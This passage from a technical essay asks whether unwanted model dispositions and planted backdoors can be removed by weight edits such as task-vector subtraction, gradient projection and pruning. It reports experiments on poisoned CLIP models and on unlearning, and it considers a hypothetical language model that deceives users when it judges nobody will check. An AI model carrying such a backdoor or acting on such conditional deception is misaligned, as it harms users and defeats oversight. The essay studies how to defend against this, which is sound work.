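| Training examples | (1, 0) → 1 | (1, 1) → 2 and (1, −1) → 0 |
| Update when trained after the disposition | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cosine with the disposition's update | 0 | 0 |
| Outputs after subtracting (0, 1) | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Update when trained from the original weights | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Cosine with the disposition's update | 0 | 0.71 |

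In both versions the weights end at (1, 1), and subtracting the disposition's update leaves (1, 0). The capability that uses only the first feature is unaffected, but the one that uses both now gives 1 and 1 instead of 2 and 0. It needs the second weight to be 1, and training it left that weight unchanged because the disposition's update had already set it to 1. An update contains only the changes made during training, so a capability can also rely on weights that its own update didn't change.

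Training the second capability from the original weights would have revealed the overlap here. But this isn't a reliable fix, because interference depends on the capability's gradients rather than its update, even when both updates start from the same weights.

Experiments on language models also show that the angle between updates poorly predicts their combined effect. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) trained LoRA updates for mathematics, code, safety and general instructions on Qwen2.5 models. They added pairs of updates at a range of strengths and compared the merged model's next-token probabilities with a prediction that assumed the two effects add up. Their interaction ratio divides the error in this prediction by the distance the merged model has moved from the original, so a ratio of zero means the effects add up exactly.

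In the 1.5-billion-weight version, a random vector combined almost perfectly with the code update, with a ratio of at most 0.5%. On code prompts, the ratio was about 2.5% for the code and mathematics updates, 8.5% for the code and safety updates, and 9.3% for two code updates from separate runs. The argument from orthogonality therefore holds fairly well for random directions but not for updates from related training.

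The ratio also depended on the prompt. After Zhu and colleagues scaled the updates to equal length, the ratio on code prompts was 6.0 percentage points higher for code with safety than for code with mathematics. It was 7.6 points higher on instructions, while on mathematics prompts the difference was 0.1 points. A pair of updates has the same cosine whatever the prompt, so the cosine can't explain why the difference varied. Measures based on the weights alone also failed to predict the ratios for new pairs of tasks.

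The difference between the two pairs also depended on the format of the prompt. On a set of public code prompts, it was 6.9 points. It was 0.3 when the researchers put the same prompts into the template used in training, and 12.5 in a chat template that the updates had not been trained on. A developer who tests an edited model only in its training format could therefore miss side effects.

These results don't directly measure how much removing a disposition would harm a model's other abilities. Zhu and colleagues added updates but did not subtract them, and their main measure covers only the first token of an answer. The effects of two updates can also add exactly even when one update harms the other's task. For example, if a safety update makes every correct code token less likely by a fixed amount, the interaction ratio is zero but the model writes worse code.

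*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) suggests one reason small overlaps can matter. It traces interference between merged updates to a small interaction within each layer, and finds that the interaction's direction matters rather than its size.

Other evidence on merging is less informative. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters on separate subjects, such as art and geography, and combined them in twos and threes. Neither the angles between the updates nor their orthogonality predicted the merged models' performance well. But the merged Llama models scored only about 0.5% on the test questions, so there was little performance to predict.

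In a more favourable case, McClendon found that merging the two agents with nearly orthogonal updates gave a model that completed about as many tasks as either agent, or as a model trained on both sets of tasks. The merged models scored lower than the separate agents on a measure that gave credit for partly completed tasks, though McClendon warns against drawing strong conclusions from this.

### Removal cost

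The removal cost of a disposition is the smallest loss of capability among all weight edits that bring the disposition below a chosen level. Let D(θ) be the strength of the disposition, such as the average log-probability of a set of flattering answers, and let L(θ) be the loss on the capability. Then

removal cost = min over Δ of L(θ + Δ) − L(θ), subject to D(θ + Δ) ≤ the chosen level

This definition says nothing about how the model acquired either behaviour. It also allows any edit Δ, not just a multiple of −τ_d.

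For small edits, we can approximate how much removing a disposition raises a capability's loss. Let g be the gradient of D, so that an edit Δ changes the disposition by about gᵀΔ. Suppose the weights are at a minimum of the capability's loss, where the slope is zero and the Hessian H describes the curvature. The edit then raises the loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ. To lower the disposition by m with the least increase in loss, we choose the Δ that minimizes ½ΔᵀHΔ subject to gᵀΔ = −m.

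We can solve this with a Lagrange multiplier μ. Setting the derivative of

½ΔᵀHΔ + μ(gᵀΔ + m)

to zero gives HΔ = −μg, and so Δ = −μH⁻¹g. Substituting this into the constraint gives μ = m/(gᵀH⁻¹g). The cheapest edit and its cost are therefore

Δ* = −m H⁻¹g / (gᵀH⁻¹g)

removal cost = m² / (2gᵀH⁻¹g)

If the loss curves upwards in every direction, any other edit that lowers the disposition by m raises the loss more. The increase in loss grows with the square of m, so the first half of the reduction accounts for only a quarter of the increase.

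The formula generalises one from pruning, which deletes weights a network doesn't need. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, calculated the smallest increase in loss from setting a single weight w_q to zero. Here g picks out one weight and m = w_q, so the increase is w_q²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq), where [H⁻¹]_qq is that weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of H. They noted that the same method works for other constraints on the weights. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023) applies the pruning formula to language models, with the Fisher information matrix in place of H.

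Hassibi and Stork also found that the edit that increases error least often changes many weights at once. Methods that deleted the smallest weights, or that ignored how weights interact, often removed the wrong ones. Their method worked better, and it adjusted the remaining weights to compensate for the deletion. Removing a disposition may likewise require changing weights that did not change when the disposition was trained.

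### Why no cosine appears in the formula

The cosine compares τ_d with τ_c, but neither appears in the formula. Both are weight changes from past training, while the capability lost by removing the disposition depends on how the disposition and the capability respond to changes from the current weights. At a minimum of the capability's loss, the slope is zero, so there is no single direction for g to be orthogonal to. Nearby, the loss rises only through its curvature, which may be large in a few directions or in thousands.

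The two capabilities in the table illustrate this. The gradient of the disposition is g = (0, 1) for both. If the loss is half the squared error, H is the average of xxᵀ over the capability's inputs. For the capability that uses only the first feature,

H = diag(1, 0)

The loss is flat along the second weight, so removing the disposition does not raise the loss. For the capability that uses both features, H is the identity matrix, and the formula predicts that lowering the disposition by 1 raises the loss by 1²/(2·1) = ½. This matches the actual rise, since both outputs are now wrong by 1. The formula therefore gives different results for two capabilities that have the same update and the same cosine.

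Subtracting the update can also raise the loss far more than necessary. Suppose g = (1, 1) and H = diag(100, 0.01), so the capability is very sensitive to the first weight and hardly sensitive to the second. If training on the disposition gave the update (1, 0), subtracting it lowers the disposition by 1 and raises the loss by ½ · 100 = 50. The least damaging edit that lowers the disposition by the same amount changes almost only the second weight and raises the loss by only 0.005. So when subtraction damages a capability, that doesn't prove that every way of removing the disposition would. The repair method of Bach and colleagues, which multiplies a gradient by the inverse of the Hessian for the data to retain, moves the weights in the direction given by the formula.

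In practice, the formula is only a rough guide because the curvature changes as the weights move. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* proves that the rise in loss from a minimum is exactly ½ΔᵀH̄Δ, where H̄ is a weighted average of the curvature along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. When the paper used a fixed curvature to predict forgetting in deep networks, the correlation between the predicted and true values fell to about 0.4.

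A large model is also unlikely to be at a minimum of the loss for every capability a developer cares about. Where a capability's loss has a nonzero gradient, some edits could both reduce the disposition and improve the capability, so the formula no longer gives a lower bound.

Flat directions cause the opposite problem. Hassibi and Stork note that H normally has directions with no curvature, and they add a small constant to make it invertible. If g has a slight component along a flat direction, the formula predicts that a long move in that direction would remove the disposition with almost no increase in loss. With a component of 0.001, lowering the disposition by 1 would require a move of length 1,000, far beyond the small edits for which the approximation holds. In a network with billions of weights, the formula could therefore predict almost no increase in loss from removing nearly any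 disposition.

### Subtracting planted backdoors

The best evidence that some behaviours are easy to remove comes from backdoors with known triggers. Abdelraheem and colleagues planted backdoors in a small CLIP model by poisoning 3% of its fine-tuning data. They estimated each backdoor's direction from 2,000 pictures with the trigger and subtracted it. The table shows the results for two of the three trigger types, a visible patch and a barely visible warp of the whole picture.

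| Task and trigger | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy with backdoor | Accuracy after subtraction | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, patch | 61.5% | 74.4% | 70.7% | 91.4% | 1.3% |
| SUN397, warp | 61.5% | 74.7% | 73.3% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 62.5% | 88.8% | 85.6% | 99.96% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-100, warp | 62.5% | 88.7% | 87.6% | 99.7% | 0.04% |
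| ImageNet, patch | 59.6% | 67.2% | 63.9% | 93.6% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet, warp | 59.6% | 67.6% | 65.8% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Subtraction almost eliminated the backdoors, and the models kept about 95% to 99% of their accuracy on clean pictures. The loss is larger as a share of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added. On ImageNet with the patch, fine-tuning had raised accuracy by 7.7 points, and subtraction removed 3.4 of them, or 44%. On CIFAR-100 with the warp, subtraction removed only 4% of the gain. These figures are upper limits on how much accuracy must be lost to remove the backdoors, because a better edit might have lost less.

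The method also removed backdoors planted in the whole of CLIP using 500,000 captioned pictures. With 1,500 triggered examples, subtraction cut the patch attack's success from 84.5% to 0.4%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.7% to 59.3%. CleanCLIP, a defence that retrains the model on 100,000 clean examples, cut the attack's success only to 4.1% and reduced accuracy to 51.4%. In a larger CLIP model, subtraction cut the success of BadCLIP, an attack designed to resist such defences, from 99.97% to 0.14%, and accuracy fell by about two points.

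Training the model to raise its loss on triggered examples worked about as well for an epoch or two, after which accuracy often dropped sharply. Since two different edits removed the backdoors with little loss of accuracy, this seems to be a property of these backdoors and not just of subtraction. A likely reason is that clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so the weights that respond to it can change with little effect on those pictures. In terms of the formula, g has a large component in directions where H is nearly flat. This can happen even if the estimated clean and backdoor updates aren't orthogonal.

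### From known triggers to hidden dispositions

The defenders in these experiments could make as many triggered examples as they liked and measure the attack's success while adjusting the strength of the subtraction, but they didn't always need the attacker's exact label or the original dataset. A vector estimated from a backdoored ImageNet model worked on a SUN397 model with the same trigger but a different target label, where it cut the patch attack's success from 91.2% to 1.0%. When the trigger was noise laid over the picture, attack success was still 5.1% after the subtraction, and the SUN397 model kept only 84% of its accuracy.

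When the trigger was unknown, Abdelraheem and colleagues reconstructed it with DECREE, an existing method that searches for a small pattern that makes the model represent all pictures containing it similarly. They then treated the reconstructed pattern as the trigger and subtracted as before. In the smaller CLIP model, this cut the success of three attacks to below 1%, and the model kept at least 90% of its clean accuracy, the minimum set in advance. In the larger model, the patch attack still succeeded 15.3% of the time. The approach couldn't be used against BadCLIP because DECREE does not detect it.

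Pawlak and colleagues tried a defence that requires no knowledge of the attack. They planted a simple backdoor of their own, with a white square as its trigger, and subtracted its vector from a model made by merging one backdoored model with nine clean ones. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a strong attack's success rate fell from 84% to 67%, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Planting a different simple trigger reduced the attack's success rate to 65%. Against the strongest attack, which combined several backdoors, the success rate stayed above 99% with either trigger.

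The generic defence worked only partly, even though the vectors for simple and strong attacks were far from orthogonal, with cosines of 0.50 to 0.67. Some of this similarity may come from subtracting the same clean model's weights from those of each backdoored model. If the three sets of weights were unrelated vectors of equal length, the two differences would still have a cosine of about 0.5. In any case, trying to remove a behaviour with a vector that points only roughly the right way can leave most of the behaviour in place.

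A hidden disposition in a language model is harder to find and remove than an unknown trigger. Suppose a model deceives its users only when it judges that nobody will check. The developer doesn't know which prompts produce the deception, so they have no examples for estimating the update to subtract. They also can't measure how often the deception still occurs, so they don't know when to stop subtracting. The disposition may also have no simple cue for a method like DECREE to find.

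Such a disposition may also act on the same inputs as useful capabilities, as flattery does. A backdoor's trigger patch almost never appears in normal use, so editing the weights behind flattery is more likely to change useful answers than editing the weights behind a backdoor. Both backdoor studies worked mainly with CLIP, and Pawlak and colleagues say it remains to be explored whether their approach applies to large language models.

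### Whether subtraction removes or suppresses

An attack success rate near zero shows that the tested trigger no longer works, but the backdoor may remain. When Abdelraheem and colleagues tested with reconstructed triggers, the real attack kept weakening as they continued to subtract after the reconstructed trigger had stopped working. The backdoor was therefore still partly active when their test first showed none. To address this, they subtracted further, typically for ten more steps, unless accuracy fell too far.

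Their main experiments measured attack success after subtraction but did not test how easily the backdoor would come back. Retraining the edited model and a clean model on the same triggered examples would show whether subtraction had only suppressed the backdoor. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with a robot skill.

The formula for removal cost has the same limitation, because m measures only how far the disposition falls at the edited weights. A stricter definition could require D to stay low after a fixed amount of such retraining. The edit with the lowest removal cost might then be very different from Δ* and have a higher cost.

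## What non-orthogonality implies

When the updates for a disposition and a capability have a clearly positive inner product, subtracting the disposition's update also removes part of the capability's update. A different edit may still remove the disposition without harming the capability, depending on where the overlap comes from.

### Where the overlap comes from

Some overlap comes from directions in which almost any training has large effects. The inputs to a weight matrix often share a large component, whatever the text is about, and gradients on unrelated data then tend to share that input direction. Ponkshe and colleagues may have observed something similar when they found that harmful and useful updates overlapped heavily. As with misaligned updates, comparing with harmless training can reveal this kind of overlap.

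Updates can also overlap because their training data look alike. If the examples of flattery and the mathematics solutions are both polite replies in the same chat template, both updates will partly reflect learning to write such replies. Orgad and colleagues had a related problem when searching for the weights behind harmful answers. The search worked much better when they left out the chat template's markup, and they suspect that the markup had biased the search towards weights that process the template. One could check for this kind of overlap by retraining one of the updates on the same content in a different format.

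Finally, the disposition and the capability may depend on the same model features. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* points out that training one then changes weights that also affect the other.

Removing a disposition can harm a capability under every method only if the capability depends on features that produce the disposition. General effects of training and shared formatting do not produce the disposition, so an edit can leave them in place. Even a shared feature may not matter much, because the disposition may also need other features that the capability does not use, and an edit could target those instead.

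### Overlapping updates and free removal

A model with two weights shows how an overlap can make subtraction harm a capability that another edit would leave intact. Let f(x) = θ·x, with both weights starting at zero. The disposition is the model's output on (1, 1), and the capability is its output on (1, 0).

Training the disposition to output 1 gives the shortest update that fits, (½, ½). The model then outputs ½ on the capability's input, (1, 0), so training the capability to output 1 adds (½, 0). The weights end at (1, ½), and the cosine between the two updates is 0.71.

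| Edit | Weights afterwards | Disposition | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, ½) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Subtract the disposition's update, (½, ½) | (½, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Add (0, −1.5) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |

Subtraction halves the capability and still leaves a third of the disposition in place. The other edit removes the disposition completely without reducing the capability, because the capability does not depend on the second weight.

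Now suppose the capability also depends on the model's current output of ½ on (0, 1). The capability's update is still (½, 0), since the second weight already has the right value, and the cosine is still 0.71. But the output on (1, 1) is always the sum of the outputs on (1, 0) and (0, 1), so any edit that changes it from 1.5 damages the capability. By the removal cost formula, the best edit subtracts 0.75 from each weight and raises the capability's loss (half the average squared error) by 0.28.

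The difference between a bad edit and a real dependence also shows up in robots. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of removing one skill, opening a drawer, from their robot model. Every method reduced the skill's success rate to zero, but the effect on the other nine skills varied widely:

| Method | Average success on the other nine skills |
|---|---|
| No removal | 93.3% |
| Subtracting the skill's task vector | 73.9% |
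| Training to raise the loss on the skill | 0.0% |
| The same, while training to keep the other skills | 88.3% |
| Retraining from the start without the skill | 95.6% |

The retrained model did as well on the other skills as the original, so they did not depend on the removed skill. The 19 points lost through subtraction came from the method. The experiment shows that a single edit can damage other skills much more than removing the skill requires, but it does not show the effect of overlap, because the skill vectors were nearly orthogonal.

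### Removing the shared part of a task vector

If much of an overlap comes from general effects of training, one remedy is to take out the shared part of a task vector before subtracting it. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, find the shared part by comparing the output directions of several updates to the same matrix. Let P₁ and P₂ be the projections onto the output directions of two updates. A direction that both updates use passes through P₁P₂ unchanged, so it has an eigenvalue of 1. In general, the eigenvalues are the squared cosines of the angles between the two spaces. The method counts a direction as shared if its eigenvalue exceeds 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 23°. It then splits the update:

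ΔW_shared = P_shared ΔW

ΔW_unique = ΔW − ΔW_shared

This works only for updates of fairly low rank. A full-rank update to a square matrix spans every output direction, so two such updates would count as completely overlapping.

Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two collections of toxic text and compared the resulting vectors with those of seven other fine-tuned models, trained on subjects such as physics and on general instructions. They removed what the toxic vectors shared with the others and subtracted the rest. The table compares this method with plain subtraction and with Model Surgery, an earlier method that edits rows of the weight matrices linked to toxicity. The control score averages four tests of mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and multilingual question answering.

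| Edit to Llama 2 7B | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Subtracting the whole vector | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Subtracting the unique part | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |

Subtracting only the unique part of the vector removed more toxicity and did less damage than subtracting the whole vector. Damirchi and colleagues attribute the whole vector's poor result to the shared part, because subtracting that part harms performance on the control tasks before toxicity has fallen far. Leaving it out let them subtract more strongly.

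The control score also fell more slowly with more comparison models. This supports the idea that the shared part consisted mainly of general effects of training and formatting, since a physics update and a toxic update have little else in common. Model Surgery achieved a similar balance with a completely different method, so the drop in control score from plain subtraction is weak evidence of how entangled toxicity is with the control tasks.

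### Projecting gradients

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, remove the overlap from each training step instead of from a finished update. Let g be the gradient for the behaviour to remove, and let T be the space spanned by the gradients on examples that the model should still handle well. A small step leaves the loss on all those examples unchanged, to first order, if it is orthogonal to T. The method therefore splits the gradient into two parts,

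g = P_T g + (I − P_T) g

and trains only along the second. The length of the first part, ‖P_T g‖, serves as its measure of entanglement.

In the example with two weights, g is (1, 1). If the capability uses only (1, 0), then T is the line along (1, 0), and projecting T out of g leaves (0, 1), the direction of the free edit. If the capability also uses (0, 1), then T is the whole plane and nothing remains. In general, the projected step still weakens the behaviour unless g lies within T.

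By that test, hardly anything in a large model is inseparable. The gradients on 1,000 examples span at most 1,000 of the model's billions of dimensions, so g will almost never lie entirely within T. But the guarantee covers only small steps and the examples used. If the projection leaves a tenth of g's length, the weights must move ten times as far as they would along g to weaken the behaviour by the same amount. The damage from curvature grows with the square of that distance, so it could be a hundred times as large. A high share of g within T therefore suggests, but does not prove, that removing the behaviour will do a lot of damage.

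Zhou and colleagues added the projection to existing unlearning methods and tested them on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained a model on all the authors, then tried to remove what it knew about 10% of them. A score from 0 to 1 measures how easily one can extract the facts. Before unlearning, a Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 0.89 on the facts to forget and 0.87 on the rest.

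| Unlearning method | Facts to forget | With projection | Facts to keep | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.203 | 0.121 | 0.568 | 0.622 |
| UNDIAL | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.354 | 0.787 |
| NPO | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.139 | 0.194 |

With UNDIAL, projection more than doubled the score on the facts to keep without weakening the forgetting. All the examples have the same format and the authors are invented, so the two sets of facts probably have little else in common. Any overlap between their gradients is therefore unlikely to reflect real dependence between the facts, and projection should work well here.

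Projection worked less well for unlearning hazardous cybersecurity knowledge in a different model, Zephyr 7B. The model originally answered 44.5% of the hazardous questions correctly and scored 58.5% on MMLU, the general knowledge test. An unlearning method called WGA reduced both scores to about 25%, the level of guessing. With projection added, the MMLU score was 55.0% but the hazardous score was 38.2%, so projection preserved general knowledge largely by unlearning less. With NPO, projection raised both scores slightly. Real dependence between the two kinds of knowledge could explain these results, since knowing how to attack a computer system draws on ordinary knowledge of how such systems work.

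The best result came from combining projection with a method that lowers the loss on retained data while raising it on the data to forget. This left the hazardous score at 23.8% and MMLU at 49.4%. Removing the hazardous knowledge therefore requires losing at most about nine points on MMLU, far less than WGA's result suggested.

### Protecting capabilities while adding a disposition

The same idea can protect capabilities when a developer adds a disposition. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes OGPSA, which projects each safety gradient away from gradients on general-capability data. In the main experiments, it protects only two directions, one computed from helpful answers and one from truthful answers, using up to 200 examples for each. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5 7B before and after supervised safety training followed by direct preference optimisation. Higher scores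 are better.

| Test | Before | Ordinary safety training | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Safety in realistic conversations (WildChat) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

Ordinary safety training lowered the model's instruction-following score by 12 points, and OGPSA avoided almost all of that loss while keeping the model about as safe. The loss was therefore not necessary for safety. But MMLU scores fell slightly more with OGPSA than with ordinary safety training, and the results for Llama 3.1 8B were less favourable. For that model, OGPSA raised the instruction-following score from 43.3 to 57.7, still below the original 67.3, and lowered the score for safety in realistic conversations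 from 59.4 to 45.8.

The method protects only what its reference data represent. In a separate test with preference optimisation alone, the SimpleQA score was 1.57 without projection, 1.94 when the method protected only the helpful direction and 3.17 when it protected only the truthful one. The directions also need to be kept up to date. Recomputing both every five steps gave a score of 3.35, while computing them only at the start gave 1.50, no better than no protection. The directions in which safety training conflicts with a capability evidently change during training, so an overlap measured at the start can soon be out of date.

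Projecting finished updates away from one another can fail. When Wang and colleagues subtracted two robot skills at once, they tried removing the part of the combined vector that overlapped with the vectors of the skills to keep. At full strength, the model still lost all its skills. At half strength, the skill they wanted to keep survived, but the robot succeeded 15% to 40% of the time at the skills they meant to erase. The vectors were already nearly orthogonal, so the projection had little to remove. The projection was also based on the other skills' past updates, but the damage depends on their current gradients.

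### The trade-off curve

A more direct way to measure entanglement is to edit a model at a range of strengths and plot the remaining capability against the remaining disposition. Each point comes from an actual edit, so it sets an upper limit on how much capability must be lost to reduce the disposition that far. If the disposition falls sharply while the capability barely changes, the two are separable. If they fall in proportion, they may be entangled, or the editing method may be poor, so the curve can't prove that one depends on the other.

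Orgad and colleagues drew such curves for harmful answers. They scored each weight on harmful answers with the measure Wei and colleagues had used for refusals, but kept the sign of the score. A negative score means deleting the weight makes harmful answers less likely. They deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or at most 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

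Their target was closer to a capability than a disposition, because they wanted to impair the model's ability to write harmful answers even when it did not refuse. They tested this by writing the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue, and by disabling its refusals. A classifier scored the answers for willingness and useful detail. The table shows how far pruning could reduce this harmfulness score without lowering the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, by more than five percentage points.

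| Model | Reduction with opening words supplied | Reduction with refusals also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 47.5% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction training only | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, pretrained | 37.1% | – |
| OLMo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after preference optimisation | 98.0% | 83.1% |

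Harmful answers were much easier to separate from factual knowledge in aligned models than in pretrained ones. In the Mistral model and the OLMo model after supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mostly by making the model refuse more, and much of the effect disappeared once refusals were disabled. After preference optimisation, most of the effect remained even with refusals disabled. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in a small set of weights, though they note that they can't fully distinguish the effect of alignment from that of additional training in general. Among Qwen2.5 models, they found no separation in one with 1.5 billion weights and the most in those with 14 and 32 billion.

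The entanglement between two behaviours can therefore change during training. Removing one may greatly disrupt the other at one checkpoint but barely affect it at a later one, so the developer has to measure the curve on the model they intend to edit.

The figures in the table come from requests similar to those used to choose which weights to prune. On a different set of requests, with opening words supplied and refusals disabled, pruning reduced the aligned Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.35. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect on harmfulness or general ability.

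### What pruning could not separate

Orgad and colleagues also tried to remove factual knowledge by the same method. As accuracy on TriviaQA fell, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. The method can't separate every behaviour from the rest of a model, which makes its success with harmful answers more informative.

The contrast also suggests that one behaviour can depend on another without the reverse being true. Writing useful instructions for making a weapon requires facts, but answering trivia questions does not require the ability to write such instructions. This asymmetry can show up in two trade-off curves, one for removing each behaviour, but not in a single cosine.

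Orgad and colleagues found another sign of dependence when they pruned the weights that Llama 3.1 8B used to recognise harmful requests. As the model lost this ability, its factual accuracy and the coherence of its answers also fell, and all three eventually collapsed. They could remove the same ability from Qwen2.5 14B with far less damage. Llama may recognise harm using the same features it uses to understand language in general, although a better method might still separate the two abilities.

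The choice of capability matters as much here as it does for plain subtraction, because a curve drawn only with TriviaQA would not show some of pruning's side effects. TriviaQA scores stayed high after pruning for harmful answers, but instruction following declined more than the other abilities tested. The pruned Llama model also refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, compared with 2.3% before pruning. Qwen2.5 14B still answered most of them but began 73.0% of its replies with an apology.

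### Emergent misalignment and relearning

Pruning also separated broad misalignment from the narrow behaviour that causes it. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical, financial or sports advice and used the models' answers to find the weights behind them in the original models. They deleted those weights and fine-tuned the pruned models on the same kind of advice. The pruned models learned to give bad advice on the trained subject as readily as before, but gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. Deleting random weights did not have this effect, and deleting the weights behind harmful answers helped only occasionally.

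This is a cleaner separation than Nadaf achieved by removing persona directions from the activations, which also prevented the narrow behaviour. But pruning sometimes harmed other abilities. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, lost significant coding ability when Orgad and colleagues pruned it using the sports data. They also deleted the weights before the models became misaligned, so the experiment does not show that the same edit would repair an already misaligned model.

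The pruned models also kept much of the knowledge they needed to write harmful answers, and pruning had mostly disrupted their ability to produce them. Fine-tuning a pruned model on 30 harmful examples largely restored its harmfulness score. The score overstated the recovery, because some answers had the form of harmful instructions but no usable content. When a judge model rated how useful the answers would be to a malicious user, fine-tuned models that had not been pruned scored a median of 9 out of 10, and the pruned models scored lower.

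### Sparse weights and singular directions

These results can be consistent with those of Ponkshe and colleagues, who found no subspace specific to safety, because a small set of important weights need not appear among an update's strongest singular directions. Suppose an update consists of a rank-one piece with singular value 10 and a change of 0.1 to a single weight elsewhere in the matrix. The single-weight change accounts for about 0.01% of the update's squared size. A comparison of the strongest directions would find only the rank-one piece, even if the single weight determined whether the model behaved safely.

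A sparse edit to many such weights is not confined to a small subspace either, because it can have a high rank. An edit that changes k weights, each in a different row and column, has rank k. If 80,000 deleted weights were spread evenly over the 224 main weight matrices of Llama 3.1 8B, each matrix would lose about 360, and the edit to it could have a rank of several hundred.

The weights behind harmful answers were also spread across the network. Orgad and colleagues could disable refusals by pruning only five to seven consecutive layers. But to impair harmful answers as much as pruning the whole model did, they had to prune half the layers in Llama, and in the two Qwen models half was not enough. Ponkshe and colleagues tried filtering one layer at a time, which would have missed a mechanism this spread out.

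Ponkshe and colleagues filtered the changes made by fine-tuning, whereas Orgad and colleagues deleted weights shaped by all of the model's training, including pretraining. A filter based on an update's strongest directions can therefore fail even when another edit would remove the behaviour with few side effects.

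## Deliberate removal compared with erosion by further training

A developer who wants to remove a disposition can edit the weights, or can keep training the model on other tasks and hope that the disposition fades. Orthogonality makes editing easier but makes fading less likely. Someone who has the disposition's update may be able to subtract it with little harm to the model's capabilities if the two don't interfere, as in the backdoor experiments with CLIP. But unrelated training that never moves the weights along that update will leave the disposition in place. If the update overlaps with those for other tasks, subtracting it can damage the model's capabilities, but further training can also overwrite the disposition.

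### Four combinations of overlap

A disposition can overlap with the capabilities the developer wants to keep, which determines the removal cost, and it can overlap with whatever training comes next, which determines how fast it erodes. Let g be the gradient of the disposition's strength D, and u the gradient of the later training loss. A training step of size η changes D by about −η⟨g, u⟩, so lowering D by m takes about

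n = m / (η⟨g, u⟩)

steps, as long as the gradients stay roughly the same. If the inner product is zero, the disposition never fades. If it is negative, later training strengthens the disposition. In the table, high overlap with later training means that the training pushes against the disposition.

| Overlap with retained capabilities | Overlap with later training | Deliberate removal | Further training |
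|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Cheap for someone who has the right vector | The disposition stays |
| Low | High | Cheap | The disposition fades and the capabilities stay |
| High | Low | Costly | The disposition stays |
| High | High | Costly | Both fade, unless the training keeps rewarding the capabilities |

The exception in the last row arises when later training pulls in two directions. Suppose a disposition and a capability both depend on one weight, w, which is now 1, the best value for the capability. Later training pulls w towards zero with strength k, but it also includes examples of the capability, which pull w back towards 1 with strength r. The training loss is

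½kw² + ½r(w − 1)²

which is lowest at w = r/(r + k). Without any examples of the capability, w falls to zero and the model loses both behaviours. If r is nine times k, w settles at 0.9 and the model keeps most of both.

These predictions also assume that training keeps its initial direction. Curvature can make that direction drift, so later training may eventually erode a disposition that was orthogonal to it at first.

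### Whether overlap speeds up forgetting

Research on how networks lose old skills while learning new ones is mostly consistent with the formula for n. In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026), a simulated network of adjustable resistors learned one task and then another. The network forgot nothing when the tasks were identical and their gradients pointed the same way. Forgetting was greatest when the second task required the opposite outputs, which made the gradients point in opposite directions. Subspace overlap would be a poor predictor here because it treats a direction and its opposite as the same.

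*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. It ranked test questions with negative gradient similarity by how negative the similarity was. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights forgot 48.9% of the MMLU questions in the most negative third, but only 1.4% in the least negative third. Forgetting was higher on medical questions, at 62.8% and 20.6%.

According to *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), networks forget least when two tasks use separate features and most when the tasks share features but use them differently. Moderately similar tasks therefore interfere more than very similar or very different ones.

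*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) reports the opposite, that forgetting rises with the angle between the tasks' gradient subspaces, with a correlation of 0.994 in simulated tasks. But Steele's derivation contains a first-order effect proportional to the cosine of the angle, so that effect shrinks as the subspaces separate, and the sign in the final formula comes from fitting it to data. On real image tasks, the correlation between angle and forgetting was −0.51 across pairs of tasks but +0.53 in a layer-by-layer analysis. Steele suspects that differences in task difficulty confound the comparison. There were also only eight to ten pairs, and Steele notes that with eight, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.2 to 0.9.

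### A backdoor that clean training leaves in place

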